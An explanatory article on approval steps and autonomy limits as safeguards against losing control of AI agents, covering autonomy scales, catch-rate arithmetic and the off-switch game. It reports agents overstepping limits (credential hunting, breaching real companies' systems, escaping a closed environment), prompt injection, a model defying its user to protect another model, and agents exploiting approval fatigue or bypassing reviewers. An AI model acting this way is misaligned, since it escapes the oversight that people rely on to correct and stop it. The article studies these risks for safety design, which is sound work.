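# Human approval and limits on autonomy as safeguards against losing control of AI systems

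## What approval steps and autonomy limits are meant to prevent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. An autonomy limit is any restriction on what an agent may do without a person. One kind is an approval step, where the agent cannot act until a person says yes. Other kinds include narrow permissions, such as letting an agent read a database but not change it, and caps on time or spending. Organisations use these limits to guard against everyday damage, such as deleted work or a leaked password, and against the larger danger that people lose the ability to direct or stop an AI system at all. Most of the evidence on how well the limits work comes from coding agents in 2025 and 2026, so applying it to agents that book travel or move money requires some care.

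### Where a person can stand

An agent works in a cycle. A person gives it a task in ordinary language, and the language model at its core proposes an action, usually a tool call such as running a command or fetching a page. Software around the model executes the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then proposes its next action. This continues until the model reports that the task is finished or something stops it.

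After the opening message, nothing in an AI agent's cycle of reasoning and tool calls requires a person. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had continued this cycle for roughly 10 to 34 hours without a human turn. Those were security tests, but ordinary use is moving the same way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions, found that its coding agent, Claude Code, was working alone for longer.

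Suppose someone tells an agent to tidy a shared folder, and it proposes to delete forty files. With a human in the loop, a person must approve the deletion before it happens. With a human on the loop, the agent starts deleting by itself while a person watches, and the person may stop it after some files are gone. With people out of the loop, nobody approves or watches, and a reviewer sees the result only after all forty files have been deleted. That is tolerable if there is a backup, because later review suits actions that people can undo. For this reason, Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without a check. A programmer can inspect the edits later using version control, the software that records every change to the code.

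*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the person prevents unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential acts; and in machine learning, the person's responses become training data. A user who clicks "approve" on a coding agent may be doing all three at once. In research on automation, "out of the loop" describes an operator who has shifted from taking part to passively receiving information, and who therefore loses track of the situation and performs badly when they have to step in. This can happen even to someone whose formal role is to oversee the system.

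Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers build agents to work out their own steps in new settings, so nobody can list all the possible sequences of actions to test beforehand, and that reviewing only the outputs at the end does not reliably catch errors. Somebody therefore has to judge actions while the agent is running. Their position paper's larger claim is that prolonged use of AI systems wears down the skills an overseer needs, but the case for oversight during the run does not depend on that claim.

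*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) presents a simple model of this arrangement. At every step, the agent chooses whether to act ("play") or defer ("ask"), while the person simultaneously chooses whether to accept the agent's choice ("trust") or review it ("oversee"). The person can substitute another action or shut the system down only when the agent asks and the person oversees. In the other three combinations, the agent's proposed action runs unchanged. The model deliberately omits any override of an agent that has not asked, because it represents settings in which forced intervention is too burdensome or not feasible.

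An approval step in the strict sense closes part of that gap. The surrounding software requires approval, so the outcome no longer depends on whether the agent chooses to ask. It still depends on the reviewer, the person who approves or refuses a proposed action. If the reviewer approves every request on trust, the same actions run as would have run without an approval step.

### Active and passive loss of control

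Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, defines control as the ability to oversee a system and to adjust or halt its behaviour when it acts in unwanted ways. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reserve "loss of control" for severe cases, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses a much lower threshold. It ties control to setting and achieving goals, and concludes that people can lose it gradually, to systems far below superintelligence.

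*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises a scale with three degrees of loss of control. In a "deviation", the harm is small and easy to interrupt. In "bounded" loss of control, the harm is severe but people can still interrupt it, and in "strict" loss of control, it is severe and persistent. An agent that deletes the wrong files and then stops when told to is a deviation. Nearly all measurements of approval steps concern events at that end of the scale, so whether the same steps would work at the other end is largely a matter of inference.

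The 2025 report also separates two routes to losing control. In active loss, the system undermines human command, for instance by hiding what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. In passive loss, people hand decisions to a system that isn't resisting control and then stop overseeing it, either because they trust it too much or because its decisions have become too opaque, complex or fast to check. Overman and Bayati add that decisions can also be too numerous to check, which is the first problem a reviewer of a long agent run meets. Competition adds to the risk of passive loss, since a company may delegate more than it would like in order to keep up with a rival.

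Researchers have concentrated on active loss of control. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of properties that could lead to it, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and judged it "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. Many of the studies used artificial settings, and none covered systems newer than mid-2025. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that existing systems lacked the capabilities for active loss of control. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* repeated that view in July, but it cites their report on this point, so the two are not independent.

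Passive loss has been studied far less, although it is the kind approval steps are most vulnerable to. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it independently, can turn approval into a formality. So can approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests repeat. An organisation could therefore move from real control to passive loss without changing its procedure.

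Bengio and colleagues hold that severe loss of control requires three things together: a system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. The developer mostly determines the capabilities and propensity, but whoever installs the agent decides how critical the systems it touches are, what access it has (to the internet or cloud computing, for example), and which actions it has permission to take. Autonomy limits restrict the opportunity for harm, and they can do so even when nobody is sure how the model will behave.

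### Four reasons for a dangerous action

A reviewer usually sees a command that may have something wrong with it, and rarely faces "loss of control" as such. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account that draws on a log of the company's incidents, gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

- **Overeagerness.** The agent pursues the user's real goal but goes further than the user would allow. One agent met a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other credentials that might work.
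- **Honest mistake.** The agent gets a fact wrong about what its action will affect. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster and tried to delete it. The job could have been a colleague's.
- **Planted instructions.** An attacker hides text in a file or web page that the agent will read, a technique known as prompt injection. The text might direct the agent to send a file of passwords to an outside address "for validation".
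- **A goal of its own.** The agent works towards something that nobody assigned. In case studies published in 2026, Anthropic gives the example of a model that acts against its user's instructions in order to protect another model.

Anthropic points out that the remedy is the same in all four cases, which is to block the action. But the cases look different to the person deciding whether to block it. An overeager action resembles sensible problem-solving. The mistaken cancellation looks fine to anyone who does not know whose job it was. Planted instructions sit in a document that the reviewer may never have opened, and an agent with a goal of its own might describe its action misleadingly. A reviewer who watches only for malice will miss the first two kinds, which are the ones for which Anthropic had real examples from internal use.

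In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not see the fourth cause in practice. In September it assessed the four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security exercises. It found recklessness, and reasoning biased towards the conclusion that the surroundings were simulated, but no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. One model identified its target as a real company and attacked anyway, because the company shared a name with the fictional target and the model assumed it was part of the exercise. This is overeagerness and honest mistake on a far larger scale than a deleted branch, and it suggests that an agent can do serious harm without having aims of its own. However, Anthropic was assessing its own models, and in September an outside investigation was still to come. The list of causes also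 comes from coding work and does not show how often each one occurs. An agent that reads email from strangers all day would presumably encounter many more planted instructions than a coding agent.

### Predictability and control

Some definitions of loss of control combine two failures. Uuk and colleagues, following the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, say that it occurs when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Yampolskiy goes further and argues that the first failure causes the second, because people cannot reliably control a system whose actions they cannot predict.

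A permission limit fixes in advance what an AI system can do. An agent with no network connection cannot send data to a stranger, so nobody needs to predict whether it would try. Within the limit, its behaviour may be as unpredictable as before. An approval step instead gives a reviewer a veto over each action as it comes up, without limiting in advance what the agent can propose. After refusing one proposal, the reviewer knows little more about what the next will be. An agent denied permission to delete a folder may propose moving it, emptying it, or doing something nobody had thought of.

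Yampolskiy's point still partly holds, because a reviewer with a veto must predict what a proposed command will do, even though they do not have to predict what the agent will propose. This is easy for "delete these forty files", but for a three-hundred-line script it may be harder than predicting the agent. A veto also covers only the steps submitted for approval, and the reviewer judges them one at a time, so a series of steps that each look harmless can add up to something the reviewer would have refused as a whole.

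Permission limits work only if they are technically enforced, not just stated in a prompt. In the incidents that Anthropic assessed, the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a faulty configuration had left the connection open. A capable system can sometimes get past a working barrier too. In July 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models under test had hacked out of a closed environment and into another company's systems. This is one reason to use approval steps and permission limits together, since a reviewer may notice an action that the permissions should have made impossible.

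### A run of 1,000 actions

The value of a veto over a long run depends on the chance *p* that a proposed action is harmful, the number of actions *n*, and the catch rate *c*, meaning the share of harmful proposed actions that a reviewer or automated check refuses. Each proposed action has probability *p*(1 − *c*) of being harmful and getting through. If the actions are independent, the chance that no harmful action gets through during the run is (1 − *p*(1 − *c*))ⁿ.

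This example assumes one harmful proposal per 1,000 actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which human testers caught 13.6% of harmful proposals and an automated check caught 89%.

| Catch rate | Harmful actions expected to get through, per 1,000 | Chance of none in 100 actions | Chance of none in 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no review) | 1.00 | 90% | 37% |
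| 13.6% | 0.86 | 92% | 42% |
| 89% | 0.11 | 99% | 90% |

If 99.9% of an agent's actions are harmless, nearly two in three unreviewed runs of 1,000 actions will still contain at least one harmful action. Having the weaker reviewer check every action raises the chance of a clean run, one with no harmful actions, by five percentage points. The stronger reviewer raises it to 90%, and reaching 99% would require a reviewer who catches 99% of harmful actions. Shortening the run can help as much as adding the stronger reviewer, since an unreviewed run of 100 actions is about as likely to be clean as a run of 1,000 under that reviewer. Splitting a long job into ten short ones doesn't reduce the risk by itself, because the total number of actions is unchanged, but it creates nine points where someone can check the work before the agent continues.

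The formula's weak assumption is that errors are independent. An agent that has mistaken someone else's files for its own is likely to repeat the error until something corrects it. If harmful actions came in bursts of five at the same average rate, about 82% of unreviewed runs of 1,000 actions would contain none, and the rest would be much worse than the table implies. A refusal early in a burst would then prevent more harm than the formula predicts, provided the reviewer stops the run to find out what went wrong. The reviewer's misses are unlikely to be independent either. Someone who has just approved one bad deletion will probably approve the next similar one, and a tired reviewer at action 900 will catch a smaller share of harmful actions than a fresh one at action 10. The formula also treats all harmful actions as equally bad, whether they overwrite a scratch file or wipe a production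 database.

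## Choosing how much autonomy to grant

Before an agent starts, somebody chooses how much it may do without its user, and this choice largely sets how long it runs before anyone checks its work. The choice is broader than a rule for each command. It determines whether the user plans the work, comments on it, approves parts of it or only reads the log afterwards. Where a law requires human oversight, the organisation can choose only arrangements that comply.

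### From operator to observer

Engineers graded automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines. For AI agents, the framework adopts the five levels from Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025).

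Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they name each level after the user's role. They illustrate the levels with one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and keep the model, tools and computer the same at every level.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user keeps control |
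|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search terms and summarises pages while the user does the research | Makes the plan and the decisions |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then does its share of the work alongside the user | Edits the plan and can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the research, asking the user which literature to explore further | Comments, requests changes and can pause the agent, but cannot take over |
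| 4 | Approver | Chooses its own sources and data, stopping for passwords and to confirm the report's format | Specifies beforehand which actions need approval, then approves or refuses them |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report alone, working around any obstacle | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

The paper's main claim is that the same model could work at any of these levels. Autonomy is a design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities and tools. An agent that can only use a calculator may run unsupervised all day and do little damage. Another might have access to the web and a company's files but check with its user before every step. Someone worried about an agent can therefore take away a tool instead of adding an approval step, which is often simpler.

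"Approver" is the second-highest level of autonomy, although the name suggests close supervision. Between approvals, the agent makes decisions that nobody reviews, such as which dataset to use and which articles to skip. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend Level 4 for work with many low-stakes decisions, and Level 1 for expert work where a mistake would have serious consequences or someone must be legally accountable for it. An agent that needs approval before every action ranks below Level 4, however capable it is.

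They also leave three problems open at Level 4. Approval fatigue may lead users to approve actions they did not mean to approve. An agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit this by gradually persuading the user to accept riskier actions. An agent told to ask before "consequential" actions may also not recognise which ones those are.

Level 5 counts as having a human on the loop only if someone is reading the log. Feng and colleagues think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed environments, where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world, and for material so complex that a user's interventions would introduce errors.

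The "user" in this definition may itself be an AI agent, so an agent at Level 4 does not necessarily have a human approver.

The level numbers also mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, compares several scales. On one, the AI is a consultant to the person at Level 2, while on the scale of Feng and colleagues, the person becomes a consultant to the AI at Level 3. A supplier's promise of "Level 3 autonomy" therefore means very little unless the supplier names the scale.

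*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) offers a scale that may be more practical for someone setting up approval steps, because it grades what an agent can cause by itself. At A0 the agent only observes, and at A1 it can recommend or propose. At A2 it can take a consequential action only after a person or an equivalent outside check has confirmed it. At A3 it acts alone within fixed bounds, and at A4 it can also delegate some of its authority to other agents. An agent's grade is separate from which tasks it is permitted to do. For example, a company could permit an agent to handle refunds but hold it at A2, so that no refund goes out without confirmation.

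### Certifying a level

Customers and other developers' agents cannot easily tell at which level of autonomy an agent operates. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" to solve this. A developer would give an independent body, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent operates at a particular level and no higher. The body would run its own private tests and then issue a certificate stating the agent's maximum level in a particular environment. A new tool or setting would invalidate the certificate, because an agent that gains access to a database, for instance, encounters new situations in which it should ask a human. The developer would then have to renew the certificate, perhaps through a faster process for minor changes.

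In the proposed test, called an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, the tester rates it Level 5. Otherwise, a standby user offers approvals and refusals, as at Level 4, then advice, as at Level 3, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

This test fits the certificate poorly because the certificate is supposed to guarantee a limit on an agent's autonomy, while the test measures the least help the agent needs to succeed. An agent that needed advice on hard benchmark tasks might go ahead without any on an easier one. A better model would also need less help and so receive a higher rating, even if its developer hadn't changed when it should stop, which undercuts the claim that autonomy is separate from capability. This problem goes away if the software around the agent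 enforces the stops, but then an inspector could learn more from examining that software than from the benchmark.

A certificate would also contain no information about the approver. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a Level 4 agent that can earn its own revenue after one simple approval is about as risky as a Level 5 agent that earns revenue on its own.

### Matching the level to the task

How much autonomy to grant depends mainly on four features of the task. The first is whether the action can be undone, since people can then review it afterward. The second is the size of the possible harm, which determines how much a single missed error would matter. The third is how easily the work can be checked, since a reviewer who can't check it only adds delay. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it and compare versions before release, whereas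 checking work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort and as much expertise as doing it. The fourth is the time available, since an approval step needs someone who can answer before the delay causes harm.

Editing a draft is the easy case. If the software saves every version, the author can restore any sentence and compare versions to see what changed. Nothing is urgent, and little can go wrong until someone publishes the text. Level 4 is reasonable here, and so is Level 5 if the author looks at the result. The author should still check new facts and references, because comparing versions won't reveal whether a fact is true or a reference exists.

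A change to a live database may not be fully reversible, even when there is a backup. Restoring last night's copy brings back deleted records, but it also removes the orders customers have placed since, and it cannot recall emails sent because of wrong data. The harm could reach every customer. However, a person can check the change if the agent first makes it on a copy and reports how many records it altered. The agent could therefore work at Level 5 on the copy, where mistakes do no harm, and need approval to make the same change on the live system. There is usually time to wait for approval, except during an outage, when an hour's delay might do more harm than a hasty repair. The owner can prepare for outages by approving a few reversible emergency measures in advance, such as switching the database to read-only.

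A payment may be impossible to reverse once the money has left the recipient's account. A reviewer can easily check the amount and the payee, but confirming that the invoice is genuine may be harder and requires evidence from a source other than the agent. Most invoices can wait a day for approval. This suggests having the agent prepare payments and a person release them. If small payments go through without approval, the organisation should cap their total as well as each payment, since a limit of $50 per payment still allows a loss of $5,000 over 100 payments.

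Many jobs combine all three tasks. A customer service agent might draft a reply, correct an order and issue a refund within a minute. The overall level of autonomy can then only be a default, and the organisation adds rules for individual actions.

### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that no one should build agents at the highest level of autonomy. Their scale grades how far the model controls the program it runs in. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths, then selects tools, then decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and executes new code. They define full autonomy as the ability to do this "beyond predefined constraints".

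The paper examines how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and security. Some benefits grow, because an agent that needs less guidance can be more helpful and save more time. But the risks to privacy, safety and security grow too, and the reason is clearest for security. Below the top level, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block communication with outsiders. At the top level, the agent can write its own code and create breaches that no developer foresaw. In another example from the paper, an agent connected to someone's bank account to shop for them could also empty the account.

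They find no clear benefit that only full autonomy would bring, so they favour semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. They also address opponents who hope that fully autonomous AI would correct for human irrationality, or that AI with general human-level abilities, which some writers expect to be fully autonomous, could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. They reply that even such a system should leave people some control.

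In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning systems and found the error. The case supports human checks, but those people had independent evidence to compare. A reviewer who sees only an agent's own description of its action is much less able to catch an error.

The paper also analyzes foreseeable harms, drawing partly on product marketing, surveys and news reports, and does not measure how often those harms occur. Its argument depends heavily on the phrase "beyond predefined constraints". Coding agents now routinely write and run new code, but one that does so in a sealed environment with no network connection is not fully autonomous in this sense. Feng and colleagues would still place it at Level 5 if its user could only watch. The two papers therefore conflict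 less than their vocabulary suggests. The 2025 argument rules out agents that can remove their own constraints, but a developer could accept it in full without asking anyone to approve each action.

### The case for granting more

Anthropic, which has a commercial interest because it sells coding agents, takes the opposing view in its February 2026 study of autonomy in use. It argues that existing models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and that requiring approval for every action creates friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits".

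The study uses two sets of data. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but that is a single product that people use mostly for programming. It also sampled 998,481 tool calls from thousands of customers of its public API, the service through which other companies build on its models, but it saw each call in isolation. Claude itself classified the data, and privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting the underlying records.

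The best-known finding is that Claude Code's longest stretches of work grew longer between October 2025 and January 2026. A stretch ends when Claude Code finishes, asks something or is interrupted. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, so by January one stretch in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. The median hardly changed, at about 45 seconds. The longest stretches shortened somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

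Anthropic infers a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. The autonomy they exercise has increased smoothly, whereas it should have jumped with each release if better models alone had caused the increase. Among Anthropic's own staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These figures are reasonable evidence that people could delegate more and still get their work done. They are weaker evidence about safety, because an agent can complete nearly all its tasks and still cause a rare accident, such as deleting a production database once a year.

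People also changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something went wrong.

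That may be right, but there are other explanations. Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default at the time, so beginners could refuse a bad step without interrupting. Experienced users may also have attempted harder tasks, which need more correction. Users interrupted mostly for practical reasons. In 32% of cases they supplied missing context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These categories do not separate out harmful actions, so experienced users' higher interruption rate does not show that they caught more of them. Mitchell and colleagues (2026) cite contrary evidence that experienced developers took an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

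Claude Code also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification, which it did more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while requests for approval or confirmation made up 11%. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

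On the public API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks but only 67% for complex ones, where approving each step is less practical. All three figures are probably too high, since Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, a run of 1,000 actions would contain about eight that nobody could undo, and a reviewer who saw only those eight could give each far more attention than one who saw all 1,000. This is perhaps the best argument against requiring human approval for every action, but it assumes that the irreversible ones can be reliably identified.

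The human testers' low catch rate, described in the previous section, also supports Anthropic's doubts about step-by-step approval. It does not show that watching works better, and the February study did not measure how many harmful actions either method stopped. Nearly half of the study's tool calls also came from software engineering, where mistakes are relatively easy to find.

Use of Claude Code has grown since then. A later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 found that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The company has also made automatic mode the default. The 20% and 40% figures in the February data date from when users had to choose to run without manual approval.

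### Handing decisions to superintelligent AI

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about a much larger grant of autonomy, which was whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI that far surpasses human intelligence. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited unnamed sources who said some Anthropic employees share the view that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it.

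Supporters of handing control to AI systems argue that once a system can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, it is irrational, or even unethical, to refuse it control. They compare this with self-driving cars: if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

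Critics see this as a slippery slope towards giving up free will. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be "okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", as Castro reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026).

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, criticized fatalism in a lecture that he later adapted as *The Silent Consensus* (2026). He said that people in the industry share an expectation that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he attributed this consensus to a sense that the outcome is inevitable, not to agreement that it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee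 of a large AI lab who fits that account. The employee did not prefer rule by a benevolent AI, but he saw no other option after superintelligence and thought it better than everyone dying.

Amodei replied on the day of the Axios report that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He distinguished between AI governing society, which he too called a terrible idea, and AI completing a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He said his view on such tasks was mixed. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that more AI agency is "clearly desirable in many cases", though he also supported limits on AI that builds more powerful AI by itself. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender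 human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, agreed with him about the slogans.

The reply did not settle what Amodei had meant before. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his previous remarks, and Axios stood by its report. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. All the executives involved sell competing products, and Anthropic's shares had started trading only the week before.

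Altman and Amodei have stated nearly the same position on governing society. The harder disagreement is about where completing tasks ends and governing begins. The comparison with self-driving cars depends on people being able to count crashes and take the cars off the road if there are too many. No comparable count exists for decisions about how to divide an economy's resources, and a society that had relied on AI for those decisions for twenty years might no longer have the people or institutions to make them itself. It could also reach that point gradually, by granting AI autonomy over many single tasks, each time because the results seemed to justify it.

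## Calculating when a person should be asked

Asking a person before an action prevents some harm but takes some of that person's time, so deciding when to ask is partly a matter of calculation. The usual starting point is a small game-theory model from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which examines when a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off. The same calculation gives the value of an approval step.

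In the game, an agent considering one action can take it at once, switch itself off, or propose it and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the agent off. The action is worth *U* to the person, and switching off is worth zero. The agent aims to maximise the person's benefit, but only the person knows *U*. In an approval step, refusing the action takes the place of switching the agent off.

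### The value of a perfect reviewer

A perfect reviewer approves an action when *U* is above zero and refuses it when *U* is below zero. The gain from asking such a reviewer is

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where E means the average over the possible values of *U*, weighted by their probabilities. The first term is the result of asking. The reviewer knows *U*, so each case ends with *U* or zero, whichever is larger, and the term averages those results. The second term is the best the agent can do alone. It has to choose before it knows *U*, so it gets the average value of acting or the zero from doing nothing, whichever is larger.

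The gain is never negative. Max(*U*, 0) is always at least as large as both *U* and zero, so its average is at least as large as the average value of either option the agent could choose by itself.

Suppose an agent proposes to delete a folder of old files. With probability 0.9 the files are junk, and deleting them is worth +10. With probability 0.1 the folder holds someone's only copy of a file, and deleting it is worth −50. Acting without asking yields 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. A perfect reviewer approves the good deletions and refuses the bad ones, which yields 0.9 × 10 = 9. Asking therefore gains 5, which is the expected harm it prevents. If each unit is worth a minute of someone's time, people should spend up to five minutes on the question.

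### Reviewers who make mistakes

Real reviewers miss harmful actions and refuse some harmless ones. Let *p* be the chance that the action is harmful, *L* the loss if it is, *b* the benefit if it isn't, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of good actions the reviewer refuses. When acting is better than doing nothing, the gain from asking is

*pcL* − (1 − *p*)*fb*

or the harm the reviewer prevents minus the benefit the reviewer blocks.

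In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, human testers caught 13.6% of harmful proposals. With that catch rate and no wrongful refusals, the gain from asking about the folder falls from 5 to 0.68. If the reviewer also refuses 3% of good deletions (an assumed figure), the gain falls to 0.41. Asking is then worthwhile only if the reviewer's attention and the delay together total less than 0.41, or about 25 seconds at a minute per unit.

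The gain also depends on how likely the action is to be harmful. This table uses the same benefit and loss. The weak reviewer catches 13.6% of harmful actions and wrongly refuses 3% of harmless ones.

| Chance the action is harmful | Best result without asking | Gain from a perfect reviewer | Gain from the weak reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.40 (act) | 0.50 | −0.23 |
| 10% | 4.00 (act) | 5.00 | 0.41 |
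| 15% | 1.00 (act) | 7.50 | 0.77 |
| 25% | 0 (do nothing) | 7.50 | −3.53 |

When the chance of harm is 1%, asking the weak reviewer does more harm than good, even if the review takes no time or money, because the harm prevented by stopping a few bad deletions is smaller than the benefit lost by blocking good ones. At 25%, asking also does more harm than good, because the agent should leave the folder alone and asking gives the reviewer a chance to approve the deletion. For this reviewer, asking is better than both deleting without approval and leaving the folder alone only when the chance of harm is between about 4% and 18%.

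More generally, the decision depends on the ratio of expected harm, *pL*, to expected benefit, (1 − *p*)*b*. Asking the weak reviewer makes sense when expected harm is between 22% and 112% of expected benefit. Below that range the agent should act without asking, and above it the agent shouldn't be able to take the action at all. A reviewer who caught 89% of bad actions and, like the weak one, refused 3% of good ones would be worth asking when expected harm is anywhere from about 3% of expected benefit to nearly nine times it. A better reviewer therefore justifies asking about more kinds of action, including some too dangerous to put to a worse one.

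These figures are rough. They assume that a wrongly refused action is lost for good, but an agent can often explain itself and try again, and accounting for this would improve the weak reviewer's results. They also treat a 1% chance of losing 5,000 as no worse than a certain loss of 50, while many organisations would consider it worse. The hardest number to obtain is *p*, because an agent usually needs to ask only when it doesn't know which folders hold somebody's only copy.

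### When an agent has a reason to defer

So far the calculation has been from the point of view of whoever sets up the approval step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use it to describe the agent's own incentive. They call the gain Δ and allow for an imperfect person:

Δ = E[π(*U*)*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the person lets an action of value *U* go ahead. If Δ is positive, an agent that maximises the person's benefit will wait for an answer. "The Off-Switch Game" proves that with a perfectly rational person Δ is never negative, and is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. This holds even for a very confident agent, although its incentive to wait is then small.

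The result depends on the agent's uncertainty. An agent that is certain the deletion is worth +10 gains nothing from asking a perfect reviewer, and it loses 0.3 on average by asking one who wrongly refuses 3% of the time. So an agent that is certain has a reason to bypass any reviewer who might make a mistake.

The value of asking depends just as much on the reviewer's competence. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. Review helps only if the reviewer is more likely to refuse bad actions than good ones. A reviewer who refused 13.6% of all deletions at random would lower the value in the folder example from 4 to about 3.5.

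When the agent's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the two requirements appear as separate terms:

Δ = σ²E[π′(*U*)] − |μ|Pr(*C*)

The slope π′(*U*) measures how much more likely approval becomes as the action gets better, so the first term is the agent's uncertainty multiplied by a rough measure of the reviewer's judgement. Pr(*C*) is the probability that the reviewer overrules the agent's best guess. The second term is the loss those interventions would cause if they were unrelated to *U*.

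To put numbers on human error, the paper assumes a "noisily rational" person, who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. Under that assumption, a reviewer refuses a harmful action at least half the time, because at worst the reviewer chooses at random. Anthropic's testers refused far less often. Someone who approves almost everything is not choosing at random, and the paper's plots of the agent's incentive do not cover that kind of reviewer, though the formula for Δ does. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the noisily rational assumption.

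A designer might respond by making the agent very uncertain. This strengthens its incentive to wait, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it also makes the agent less useful, because it can no longer tell which actions are worth proposing. The agent is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. The loss from excess uncertainty also grows with the number of actions the agent can choose from, which is a concern for general-purpose agents.

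### Objections to the model

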